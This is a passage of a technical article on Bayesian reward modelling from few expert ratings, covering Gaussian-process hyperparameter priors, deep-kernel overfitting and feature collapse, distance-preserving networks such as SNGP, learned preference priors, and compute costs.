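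The case study *Optimizing Gaussian Processes Hyperparameters* shows how badly maximization can go. The data came from a Gaussian process with a signal standard deviation of 3, a length scale of 5.5 and a noise standard deviation of 2. From one starting point, the optimizer returned a length scale of 0.33 and noise of 0.20. From another, it returned 0.23 and 1.82. Both fits were far too wiggly. (Maximization has further problems when a neural network supplies the features and is trained at the same time.)

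### Priors on the settings, and averaging over them

Anyone who has watched a robot stack cups would rule out a length scale of 1 mm. A prior $p(\theta)$ on the settings puts this knowledge into the model. The simplest way to use the prior is to maximize $\log p(\mathbf y\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)$, which still gives a single value of $\theta$.

A flat prior is a poor default. The sequel, *Bayesian Inference of Gaussian Processes Hyperparameters*, explains that the data carry no information about length scales longer than the largest distance between inputs, so with a flat prior the sampled length scales reached about $10^{307}$. The data also carry no information about length scales shorter than the smallest distance, where the function can pass through every point with zero noise. The remedy was an inverse-gamma prior with 1% of its probability below a lower limit and 1% above an upper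 one. For the ten cup episodes, 1 cm and 84 cm would be natural limits.

Default priors in software are set for inputs on a particular scale. Mutoh and Heo report that the R package GPBayes by default confines the length-scale parameter $\theta_i$ in $e^{-(x-x')^2/\theta_i}$ to values between 0 and 1. With distances in centimeters, episodes 2 cm apart then have a correlation of at most 0.02, and most ratings barely affect predictions for other episodes. In one of their tests, on a single-input function, this prior gave a flat prediction that missed the data points, although the method for proposing new samples was partly responsible.

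The full Bayesian treatment keeps many settings instead of one. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability, draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ from $p(\theta\mid\mathbf y)\propto p(\mathbf y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$. If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are an episode's posterior mean and variance under the $j$-th draw, the combined prediction has

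$$\bar\mu=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\mu_j,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\sigma_j^2+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M(\mu_j-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The second part of the variance is the disagreement between settings, which is left out when only one setting is chosen. With equal weight on the two explanations, the cup at 2.5 cm gets a score of 0.26 ± 0.80.

In the case study, averaging over the settings worked where maximization failed. With the inverse-gamma prior, maximization shrank the signal standard deviation to about 0.0005 and attributed everything to noise. Sampling with the same prior gave distributions that covered all three true values, though the data came from exactly the kind of model being fitted, which is the easiest case. For classification labels, such as success marks, *Pseudo-Marginal Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Processes* (2013) also found that averaging helped most on small data sets.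 *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?* (2021) points out that restarting the optimizer is no substitute for averaging, because it can find a better maximum but can't represent uncertainty about the settings.

The disagreement between settings can also guide labeling. Riis and colleagues requested the label for which the sampled settings' mean predictions differed most. In the cup example, that would be a second rating of the episode that scored 1.6, whose predicted score is 1.52 under one explanation and 0.52 under the other. Having the expert rate the same episode again directly tests how noisy the ratings are.

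On six simulators, starting from three labels, this rule reduced the negative log marginal likelihood by 41% on average over the learning curve, compared with always labeling the most uncertain point. It reduced prediction error by only 9%, and a variant that maximizes all of $\bar\sigma^2$ reduced it by 12%. The final predictions still used only the most probable settings, so these results support averaging over settings to choose what to label rather than to score episodes.

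### Length scales for episodes with many features

A length scale that works with six features can make the ratings useless with 24. If features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared distance between two episodes is $D/6$, where $D$ is the number of features. With a length scale of $\ell=0.5$, two episodes at that distance have a correlation of 0.14 when $D=6$ and 0.0003 when $D=24$. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) calculated that with this length scale and 24 inputs, even 5,000 observations were practically independent of one another.

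They let the length scales grow with the square root of the number of inputs, through the prior

$$\log\ell_i\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\mu_0+\tfrac12\log D,\;\sigma_0^2\right),\qquad \mu_0=\sqrt2,\quad\sigma_0=\sqrt3 .$$

The prior's most probable length scale is 0.5 for six inputs and 1 for 24, which keeps the correlation in the example at 0.14. The method also fixes the signal variance at 1, because repeated refitting tended to shrink it. With these two changes, a standard search for the best input beat specialized methods on three of five real-world tasks, including one with 6,392 inputs. On artificial functions where only a few inputs mattered, it came second to a method that assumes this.

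The reasons for this success are in dispute. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, attribute many earlier failures to the optimizer's starting point. If the initial length scales are too short, all correlations are near zero and the gradient vanishes, so the optimizer can't improve the length scales. They found that maximum likelihood is enough once the starting point is corrected. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proposes an even smoother prior, using a modified linear kernel. It explains that length scales can't grow faster than $\sqrt D$, because the prior would then allow only constant functions. *BO-Arena*, a benchmark from November 2026, calls the scaled prior arguably the simplest solution so far.

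All this work is about finding one good input, not scoring a whole archive with calibrated uncertainty. The distance calculation still applies to reward models, and 20 ratings leave much less room for error than the thousands in Hvarfner and colleagues' calculation.

### Cross-validation

The other standard criterion, which Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, lists beside the marginal likelihood, is cross-validation. It fits the model without some of the ratings and checks how well it predicts them. A Gaussian process can leave out each rating in turn without refitting. For a zero prior mean, the prediction for rating $i$ from all the others has mean and variance

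$$\mu_{-i}=y_i-\frac{[A^{-1}\mathbf y]_i}{[A^{-1}]_{ii}},\qquad \sigma_{-i}^2=\frac{1}{[A^{-1}]_{ii}} .$$

Summing the log probabilities of the left-out ratings gives a score for each choice of settings. For the ten cup episodes, the score is −13.6 for the long length scale and −14.0 for the short one. The long length scale, which is the more sensible explanation, is favored by a factor of only 1.5 in probability, so cross-validation doesn't decide between the two either.

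### Weight priors in reward networks

Neural reward models have the same settings in a different form. Take a score $r=\mathbf w^\top\boldsymbol\phi+b$, where the vector $\boldsymbol\phi$ comes from a network's last hidden layer and the weights have the prior $\mathbf w\sim\mathcal N(\mathbf 0,\alpha^{-1}I)$. The prior variance of a score (ignoring $b$) and of a score difference are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf w^\top\boldsymbol\phi)=\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol\phi\rVert^2}{\alpha},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(r_A-r_B)=\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol\phi_A-\boldsymbol\phi_B\rVert^2}{\alpha}.$$

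The precision $\alpha$ therefore acts as an inverse signal variance. If it gives score differences a standard deviation of 0.1, then before the expert has answered anything, the Bradley-Terry model (with $\beta=1$) puts nearly every preference probability between 45% and 55%. If the standard deviation is 10, about three quarters of these probabilities start above 95% or below 5%.

Weight decay, which adds $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2$ to the training loss, corresponds to a zero-mean Gaussian prior on $\mathbf w$ with precision $\alpha$. If the software averages the loss over $n$ labels instead of summing it, the effective precision is $n\alpha$, so keeping $\alpha$ fixed as labels are added tightens the prior.

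Zhou and Biyik's method first trains a network on a small warm-up set, then puts a zero-mean Gaussian prior on deviations from its weights in a low-dimensional subspace. This centers the prior on the warm-up network, so unfamiliar behavior starts with the score that network gives it, not with zero. The method also needs noise covariances fixed in advance.

Comparisons can't determine the zero of the reward scale, so an offset $b$ whose prior is independent of the weights keeps that prior however many comparisons are collected. An offset added to every step also has no effect on comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change the policy. Adding 0.01 per step gives a 200-step episode 0.8 more additional reward than a 120-step one, so a positive offset favors longer episodes and a negative one favors ending early. A few numerical ratings, or a behavior whose score is fixed by definition,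 can determine the offset.

### Priors learned from earlier labels

If experts have already labeled many similar tasks, a model can learn its prior from those labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) does this for language-model responses. Its network reads $N$ labeled comparisons, then a prompt and a response to score. The network adapts to the comparisons without changing its weights, so the weights serve as the learned prior.

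For each response the network outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$. For a preferred response $w$ and a rejected one $l$, these define a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability $z$ that the expert prefers $w$:

$$z\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,(1-\mu)\tau\big),\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_w-u_l)}},\qquad \tau=\operatorname{sp}(s_w)+\operatorname{sp}(s_l)+1,$$

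where $\operatorname{sp}(x)=\log(1+e^x)$. The mean $\mu$ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and a larger $\tau$ makes the distribution narrower. Training minimizes

$$-\mathbb E[\log z]+\frac{\lambda}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(\mu\tau,(1-\mu)\tau)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\big).$$

The first term rewards confidence in the observed choice, and the second pulls the distribution toward a uniform one. For a single training pair, Hong and colleagues prove that the best values are

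$$\mu^*=\frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda},\qquad \tau^*=2+\frac N\lambda .$$

This is the ordinary Beta posterior after $N/\lambda$ wins for the preferred response and no losses. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value used in the main experiments, one demonstration gives $\mu^*=0.92$ and $\tau^*=12$. The designer's choice of $\lambda$ therefore sets how fast confidence grows with the number of demonstrations.

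The team trained models with three to four billion parameters on a public preference dataset, using up to 16 demonstrations at a time. They then tested accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs where random guessing scores 50%.

| Demonstrations | Chat | Safety | Code | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 66.6 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
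| 64 | 70.1 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| None (static Bradley-Terry model) | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |

With eight demonstrations, the adaptable model was still behind an ordinary one, and with 64 it was barely ahead. Its performance also depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. With one demonstration, chat accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.6 points over four random draws.

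The advantage appears when preferences differ from those in training. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels of the demonstrations on safety and helpfulness benchmarks, and the model followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of new pairs, which a static model can't do. They also reversed only a fraction of the demonstrations and compared that fraction with the share of new pairs the model judged by the reversed preference. On moral dilemmas, the average gap between the two fell from 0.099 with eight demonstrations to 0.076 with 64.

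This gap is called a calibration error, but it doesn't measure whether the model's stated probabilities are accurate. A model could follow the reversed preference on exactly 30% of pairs and still assign 99% probability to each of its answers.

The pull toward the uniform distribution caused most of the improvement. On another safety dataset with 32 demonstrations, the gap was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on demonstrations, 0.25 for the Beta model without the pull, and 0.10 for the Beta model with it. With four demonstrations, a constant weight on the pull worked better than a weight of $\lambda/N$ (0.20 against 0.24).

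The team also used the model as the reward for training a small language model on math problems, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as demonstrations. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for a static reward model and 50.4% for a program that checked the final answers. With a prior weight of $\lambda=0.5$ instead of 0.1, accuracy reached only 50.2%, below the static model's result.

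The reward in this experiment was $\operatorname{sp}(s)\times u$, which shrinks uncertain scores toward zero. Like a zero prior mean, this raises the reward of a bad response whose utility is negative. The reward also depends on the undetermined offset in the utilities. Utilities of −1 and −0.5 with confidence factors of 0.1 and 1 give rewards of −0.1 and −0.5, so the worse response gets the higher reward. Adding 2 to both utilities leaves every comparison unchanged but gives rewards of 0.1 and 1.5, which reverses the order of the rewards.

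When the new task is unlike the old ones, the learned prior can help little or do harm. Accuracy on code rose only from 50.2% to 55.4% with 64 demonstrations, and Hong and colleagues warn that the model's flexibility also lets someone steer it toward harmful preferences. The training objective doesn't widen uncertainty on unfamiliar tasks, because $\tau^*$ depends only on $N$ and $\lambda$. A Gaussian process with fixed settings, by contrast, returns to its prior variance far from the rated episodes.

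## Deep kernels and why they overfit small label sets

Su and colleagues kept their dialogue embeddings fixed while the Gaussian process learned from ratings. Deep kernel learning trains both together. It applies an ordinary kernel $k_0$ to the output of a neural network $g_w$ with weights $w$:

$$k(\tau,\tau')=k_0\big(g_w(\tau),g_w(\tau')\big).$$

In *Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) fit the network weights and kernel settings together by maximizing the marginal likelihood. The network was meant to learn which features matter, and the Gaussian process was meant to supply the uncertainty. A user with an archive of robot episodes would then not need to design features or choose among sequence kernels.

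Wilson and colleagues tested the method on large regression datasets, with 2,565 to 2 million examples, and it usually had a lower error than a stand-alone network or a Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel. On one dataset of 40,000 examples, its error was 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the network and 0.06 for the Gaussian process. They expected the marginal likelihood to control the model's complexity "without the need for regularization or cross-validation".

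That expectation is reasonable for a kernel with four settings. But a network that reduces 200 episode features to two, through layers of 100 and 50 units, has about 25,000 weights. With a set of 50 ratings, that is about 500 weights per rating.

### The overfitting argument

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that the marginal likelihood can't control this many weights. Their argument has four steps:

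1. If the signal variance is free, the fit term at the optimum is a constant that depends only on the number of labels.
2. Training can then improve only the complexity term.
3. The complexity term improves when the kernel makes inputs more correlated.
4. A flexible network can correlate nearly all inputs, except where this would make the observed labels improbable.

Step 1 takes one derivative. As before, let $A=K+\sigma_n^2I=s^2C$, so that $C$ holds the correlations between episodes plus the noise as a fraction of the signal variance $s^2$. With a zero prior mean and $n$ labels,

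$$\log p(\mathbf y)=-\frac n2\log s^2-\frac12\log|C|-\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\mathbf y^\top C^{-1}\mathbf y+\text{const}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero gives $\hat s^2=\frac1n\mathbf y^\top C^{-1}\mathbf y$. Substituting this into the last term, which measures fit, gives

$$-\frac{1}{2\hat s^2}\,\mathbf y^\top C^{-1}\mathbf y=-\frac n2 .$$

With 50 ratings the fit term is −25, whatever features the network has learned.

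Two episodes with correlation $\rho$ and negligible noise illustrate step 3. Here $|C|=1-\rho^2$, so $-\frac12\log|C|$ rises from 0 at $\rho=0$ to 0.83 at $\rho=0.9$ and 1.96 at $\rho=0.99$.

To illustrate step 4, suppose the expert labeled four episodes, two +1 and two −1, and the noise variance is 1% of the signal variance. The network can keep all four far apart, or it can map them in pairs onto two distant points.

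| | All four apart | Equal ratings paired | Opposite ratings paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit term | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| $-\frac12\log\lvert C\rvert$ | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Best signal variance $\hat s^2$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −5.7 | −0.4 | −11.0 |

Pairing the episodes with equal ratings makes the labels about 200 times more probable than keeping the episodes apart. The gain is the same whether the network pairs them by where the cup ended up, by the gripper's position or by the lighting in the room. Four labels aren't enough to distinguish between these features, and 50 may not be either.

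Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute step 2 because $\hat s^2$ depends on the kernel and the labels, so fit still affects the marginal likelihood. Otherwise, they point out, maximizing it would always give ordinary Gaussian processes enormous length scales and nearly straight fits. The last two columns of the table illustrate the objection. They have the same $|C|$, but pairing opposite ratings needs a signal variance of 100, which makes the marginal likelihood much worse.

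The objection is correct, but it doesn't rule out overfitting. A network with 25,000 weights can move equally rated episodes closer together while keeping others apart, which a single length scale can't do. The reply reports no new experiments on the failures that Ober and colleagues found, and it acknowledges that the marginal likelihood can overfit.

### Worse than an ordinary network

Ober and colleagues first fitted a deep kernel to 200 points with one-dimensional inputs, using a network with layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features. The fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly. The same network trained on squared error overfitted less, and a plain Gaussian process gave a smooth fit. In five runs from different starting weights, the deep kernel's fit term settled near −100, as step 1 predicts for 200 labels, but the final curves differed widely. The runs with the highest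 marginal likelihood had correlations near 1 between almost all pairs of inputs. The deep kernel overfitted substantially more on a smaller subset of the points.

They then compared models on five standard regression datasets, each with 20 random train-test splits. The table gives the average log-likelihood of a held-out label, where higher is better. "Full batch" means every training update uses all the labels, and "minibatch" means it uses a small random subset.

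| Dataset | Plain Gaussian process | Network, full batch | Deep kernel, full batch | Deep kernel, minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.41 | −67.55 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
| Kin40k | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

With full batches, the deep kernel did worse than the network on Energy, Power and Protein, even though the network cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. On Boston, one of the two small datasets, the deep kernel had a log marginal likelihood of 2.47 per label, compared with −1.66 for the plain Gaussian process. It fitted the training labels almost perfectly but predicted held-out labels far worse.

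Minibatches helped on all five datasets. Ober and colleagues conclude that earlier successes of deep kernels came mostly from the random noise that minibatches add to training, not from the marginal likelihood. The improvement is little reason to trust a deep kernel with 50 ratings. Even with minibatches, the plain Gaussian process was better on Boston, and in a later experiment on face images, raising the batch size from 100 to 200 made the held-out likelihood much worse.

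### Confident scores for unfamiliar episodes

In the cup-stacking example, suppose the network uses the gripper's position to map episodes with equal ratings in the four-episode table to the same point. It then maps an unrated episode, in which the arm drops the cup and hovers over the empty rack, to the same point as the two successes. The Gaussian process gives this episode a score of 1.00 ± 0.05. If the kernel had treated the episode as uncorrelated with the rated ones, with the same signal variance of 0.50, the score would have been 0.0 ± 0.7.

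This is an example of feature collapse, in which a network maps inputs that differ in important ways to the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that feature collapse makes a Gaussian process assign low variance to inputs unlike any in its training data. The variance formula is still correct, but it uses distances between features, and the features no longer distinguish these inputs from the training data.

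Every use of the uncertainty then fails. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the hovering episode's score only to 0.95, and a rule that sends uncertain episodes to the expert leaves it out. A held-out set is unlikely to reveal the problem if it comes from the same rated episodes. For this reason, Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that log-likelihood on ordinary test data is not a useful check for feature collapse.

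Researchers still train deep kernels this way. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (2026) fits the network and kernel jointly by marginal likelihood and uses the variance to choose measurements. It states that this variance is conditional on the fitted weights, so it excludes uncertainty about whether the network learned the right features.

### Averaging over network weights

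A fully Bayesian treatment averages over many plausible networks instead of using one. Some would group episodes by gripper position and others by cup position, so their predictions for the hovering episode would differ, and those differences would add to its predictive variance. The formulas are the same as for averaging over kernel settings.

Ober and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to move through the space of weights, to sample the weights for their 200-point problem. The overfitting disappeared, including on the smaller subset, and the uncertainty outside the data was wider than with the plain Gaussian process.

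For larger problems, they used a sampler that needs less compute and works by adding noise to ordinary training. When predicting age from 20,000 face images, it raised the deep kernel's held-out log-likelihood from −6.88 to 0.42. An ordinary network with sampled weights reached 0.39, so nearly all of the improvement came from averaging over sampled weights. On an image classification task, the deep kernel still did clearly better than the ordinary network (−1.11 against −1.89).

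With few labels, each sampling step takes little compute, but most of the weights remain undetermined. Their posterior then stays close to the prior, usually independent Gaussians, which encodes no knowledge about robots or cups. Sampling is also difficult for a video encoder with millions of weights.

### Features that preserve distance

Another remedy restricts the network so that different inputs can't end up too close together. A mapping $h$ is bi-Lipschitz if it neither shrinks nor stretches distances by more than fixed factors. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, aims for this property in a network built from residual blocks. Each block adds a correction to its input, $h_l(x)=x+g_l(x)$. If no correction stretches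 distances by more than a factor $\alpha<1$, then after $L$ blocks

$$(1-\alpha)^L\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;(1+\alpha)^L\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Spectral normalization enforces the limit. After each training step, it estimates the most each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a chosen value. SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process built from random features, a finite set of random functions whose inner product approximates the kernel.

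Liu and colleagues trained a language model to recognize requests for 150 services, using 150 sentences per service, and tested whether it could detect requests that belonged to none of them. The detection scores in the table are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Expected calibration error | Detection of unfamiliar requests | Milliseconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
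| Ordinary network | 0.024 | 0.757 | 10 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 0.075 | 0.831 | 19 |
| SNGP | 0.014 | 0.880 | 17 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.013 | 0.862 | 84 |

Adding a Gaussian-process layer without spectral normalization made calibration three times worse than in the ordinary network. SNGP, which uses both, matched the ensemble in about a fifth of the running time.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) combines the same restriction with inducing points, a small set of reference inputs that summarizes the Gaussian process. One test measured how often a model trained on photographs of objects and animals was more uncertain about a house-number image than about a new photograph like those it was trained on. An earlier deep-kernel method scored 50%, no better than chance, without the restriction and 96% with it. The two versions also used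 different network architectures, so the restriction may not explain the whole gain. DUE scored 95.8%, SNGP 94.0% and an ensemble of five networks 96.7%.

Their medical benchmark has about 750 data points, which is closer to the size of a set of expert ratings. The task was to predict how much a treatment would help each person and to refer uncertain cases to a specialist. Referring the most uncertain 10% of cases instead of a random 10% cut DUE's error from 0.91 to 0.48, and an ensemble's from 1.14 to 0.76. This is good evidence that distance-preserving deep kernels can work with hundreds of labels, but 750 is still 15 times as many as 50.

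The mathematical guarantee is weak for deep networks. With $\alpha=0.5$ and ten blocks, the network can still shrink distances to a thousandth of their original size or stretch them 58-fold. In the photograph experiment, DUE used a limit of 3 instead of a value below 1, so the inequality doesn't rule out collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also note that the layers that reduce image resolution aren't bi-Lipschitz.

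A network that preserves distances can't discard irrelevant differences. It keeps two otherwise identical successes apart if they were filmed in different lighting, so a rating of one gives the model less information about the other, which is a problem when labels are few. Preserving distances prevents false confidence, but it doesn't identify which differences matter to the expert. It therefore works best on inputs whose distances already reflect relevant differences, such as object positions rather than raw pixels.

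Recent work has kept the restriction. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it in deep kernels that guide an agent's exploration, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses it in models that predict several related outputs.

### Pretraining and freezing

To keep the marginal likelihood from distorting the features, a user can train the network on something other than the expert's ratings, freeze its weights, and fit only the few settings of an ordinary kernel. Su and colleagues' dialogue encoder is an example.

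Ober and colleagues compared freezing with further training. On 5,000 images of handwritten digits, continuing to train a network as part of a deep kernel led to significant overfitting, while freezing it gave the best test accuracy by a small margin. On the face images, the result depended on the batch size:

| Batch size | Frozen: held-out log-likelihood | Trained further: held-out log-likelihood |
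|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.55 ± 3.42 | −4.74 ± 1.35 |
| 200 | −5.36 ± 4.78 | −10.43 ± 2.94 |

The ± figures are standard errors over only three runs, so neither difference is reliable. In both experiments the networks had also learned from the same labels as the Gaussian process, so the comparison doesn't measure how well pretraining on unlabeled episodes works.

*DTI-GP* (2025), a model that predicts whether a drug binds to a protein, follows this approach to limit overfitting. It computes standard descriptions of the molecules and proteins in advance, so the deep kernel has much less to learn.

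Frozen features can already be collapsed before the expert rates any episodes. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse to neural collapse, the tendency of classifiers to map all inputs of a class to nearly the same features. A network pretrained to recognize which task a robot is doing might therefore give good and bad attempts at the same task almost identical features. Pretraining on reconstruction or prediction avoids this cause of collapse, although the features can still fail to capture a brief contact with a wine glass. Freezing is still the safest of these remedies with 50 ratings, because it reduces the number of fitted values from thousands to a handful.

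### Stopping early or changing the objective

Early stopping limits how much the network can merge episodes after it has fitted the labels, but there is little direct evidence for this in deep kernels. Choosing when to stop normally requires held-out labels, and ten held-out ratings give a very noisy signal. Training is also unstable. The marginal likelihood in Ober and colleagues' small experiment had many sudden spikes, so stopping a few steps earlier or later could give a different model.

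*GP-Adapter* (2026), a method for recognizing unfamiliar images from a few examples per class, tries a range of length scales, discards those whose log marginal likelihood exceeds a fixed cap, and keeps the best of the rest. This treats a very high marginal likelihood as a sign of overfitting, but someone has to choose the cap.

Wilson and colleagues' reply recommends the conditional marginal likelihood for small datasets. It is the probability of some of the labels given the others:

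$$\log p(y_{m+1},\dots,y_n\mid y_1,\dots,y_m).$$

A network that merges episodes for the wrong reason may predict the remaining labels badly, which this objective penalizes. The reply cites earlier experiments in which the objective improved deep kernels, especially on smaller datasets. With 50 ratings and $m=25$, however, it evaluates thousands of weights on only 25 labels, and perhaps none of those labels is for an episode like the hovering one.

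If many related tasks are available, the network can learn from predictions on all of them. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) speculates that this may discourage feature collapse, because a collapsed kernel makes overconfident predictions that the objective penalizes heavily.

### A preference model that consults a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses SNGP in a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads a prompt and two language-model responses together and predicts which response people prefer. When the prediction is uncertain, DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model, decides instead.

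Comparing two responses directly avoids the undetermined offset in separate scores, which can make an ensemble's members disagree even when they imply the same preferences. The network turns each pair into a vector of 4,096 random features, $\phi$. A linear layer gives a preference strength $g$, and the uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\tau I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top .$$

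The sum runs over the training pairs, $p_i$ is the predicted preference probability for pair $i$, and $\lambda=10$ and $\tau=0.001$ are fixed. A pair unlike the training pairs has a large $u$. The model divides $g$ by $u$ before converting it to a probability, but this has little effect. At $g=2$, the probability is 82% for $u=1.30$ and 80% for $u=1.45$, the lowest and highest thresholds in the benchmark tests. Since the division never changes which response wins, the uncertainty improves accuracy only when it is used to choose which pairs go to the judge.

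Xu and colleagues trained all the network's weights on 6,766 human preferences. They stopped after two passes to prevent overfitting and used a third pass to compute $\Sigma$. They then compared their rule for choosing which pairs to send to the judge with choosing the same number at random. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, and RM-Bench has 11,943 harder comparisons in which style can mislead a reward model.

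| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

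The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, but the rule was still more efficient. On RewardBench it reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random selection took 361 seconds to reach 88.2%. The uncertainty only roughly predicts individual errors, though. A conference poster by Xu and colleagues reports correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 and −0.23 on the two benchmarks.

The effect on trained policies was small. Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train a language model on 19,456 prompts, then measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of an older GPT-4 model on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The win rate was 28.1% without the stronger judge, 28.5% when about 18% of pairs were sent to it at random, and 29.8% when pairs were selected by uncertainty. The confidence intervals overlap, extending about two points either way. On another benchmark, MT-Bench,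 random selection did slightly better than selection by uncertainty at one of the three thresholds.

These results show that the uncertainty finds pairs worth a second opinion better than chance, but not that SNGP is the best way to find them, because random selection was the only rule it was compared with. A simpler rule could send the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 50% for a second opinion. Xu and colleagues argue that many of those pairs reflect real disagreement between people, which a better judge can't resolve. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, recommends treating distance from the training data and closeness to the decision boundary as equally important.

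The experiment is also a weak test of distance preservation, because Xu and colleagues applied spectral normalization only in the model's last decoder block. Any protection against collapse in the earlier blocks had to come from pretraining and the short training run. The model was also trained on 135 times as many labels as a set of 50 rated episodes would provide.

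## The cost of scoring many unlabeled episodes

Gaussian processes become slow when there are many labels, because an exact fit to $n$ labels takes about $n^3$ operations. Rathore, Frangella and colleagues (2025), in *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project*, put the practical limit of the standard method at roughly 10,000 labels. A few hundred expert-rated episodes are far below that limit. The number of unlabeled episodes, $m$, can be much larger, because the computation needed to score them grows only in proportion to $m$.

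Suppose the expert has rated $n=200$ episodes, another million are unrated, and each episode has $T=1{,}000$ steps. The table shows the number of main operations, without constant factors. The last column is based on a processor that performs ten billion operations per second.

| Task | Operations | Count | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the model | $n^3$ | 8 million | 0.001 seconds |
| Mean score of every unrated episode | $mn$ | 200 million | 0.02 seconds |
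| Variance of every score | $mn^2$ | 40 billion | 4 seconds |
| Step comparisons for the sum kernel | $mnT^2$ | $2\times10^{14}$ | 5.6 hours |
| One joint draw of all the scores | $m^3$ | $10^{18}$ | 3 years |

The first three rows cover all the computation a model needs when its kernel compares short lists of features, as in Daniel and colleagues' grasping experiments. Such a model can compute exact scores for the whole archive in a few seconds. Using comparisons instead of ratings adds little time, since finding the peak for a Laplace approximation repeats the first row's computation perhaps ten times, which still takes about a hundredth of a second.

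### Where the cost arises

The sum kernel, which follows from treating an episode's score as the sum of its step rewards, compares every step of one episode with every step of another. That is a million comparisons for each of the 200 million pairs of episodes. If 20 numbers describe each step, a comparison takes at least 20 operations, which increases the time from 5.6 hours to more than four days. The alignment and signature kernels also need time proportional to $T^2$ per pair.

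Joint draws, which preserve the correlations between scores, are hard to scale for a different reason. The standard way to draw all $m$ scores at once is to compute their $m\times m$ posterior covariance matrix and take its square root. For a million episodes, this matrix has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up eight terabytes.

Refitting multiplies the computing time because a new length scale changes every kernel value. Averaging over 100 sampled settings turns 5.6 hours into 23 days. Most of this work is avoidable. Choosing the settings requires only the kernel values among the 200 rated episodes, which take about 20 billion step comparisons, or two seconds. If the expert rates episodes in rounds, searching 10,000 randomly chosen candidates for the next one to rate takes about three minutes. The full archive then needs to be scored only once, at the end.

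### Random Fourier features

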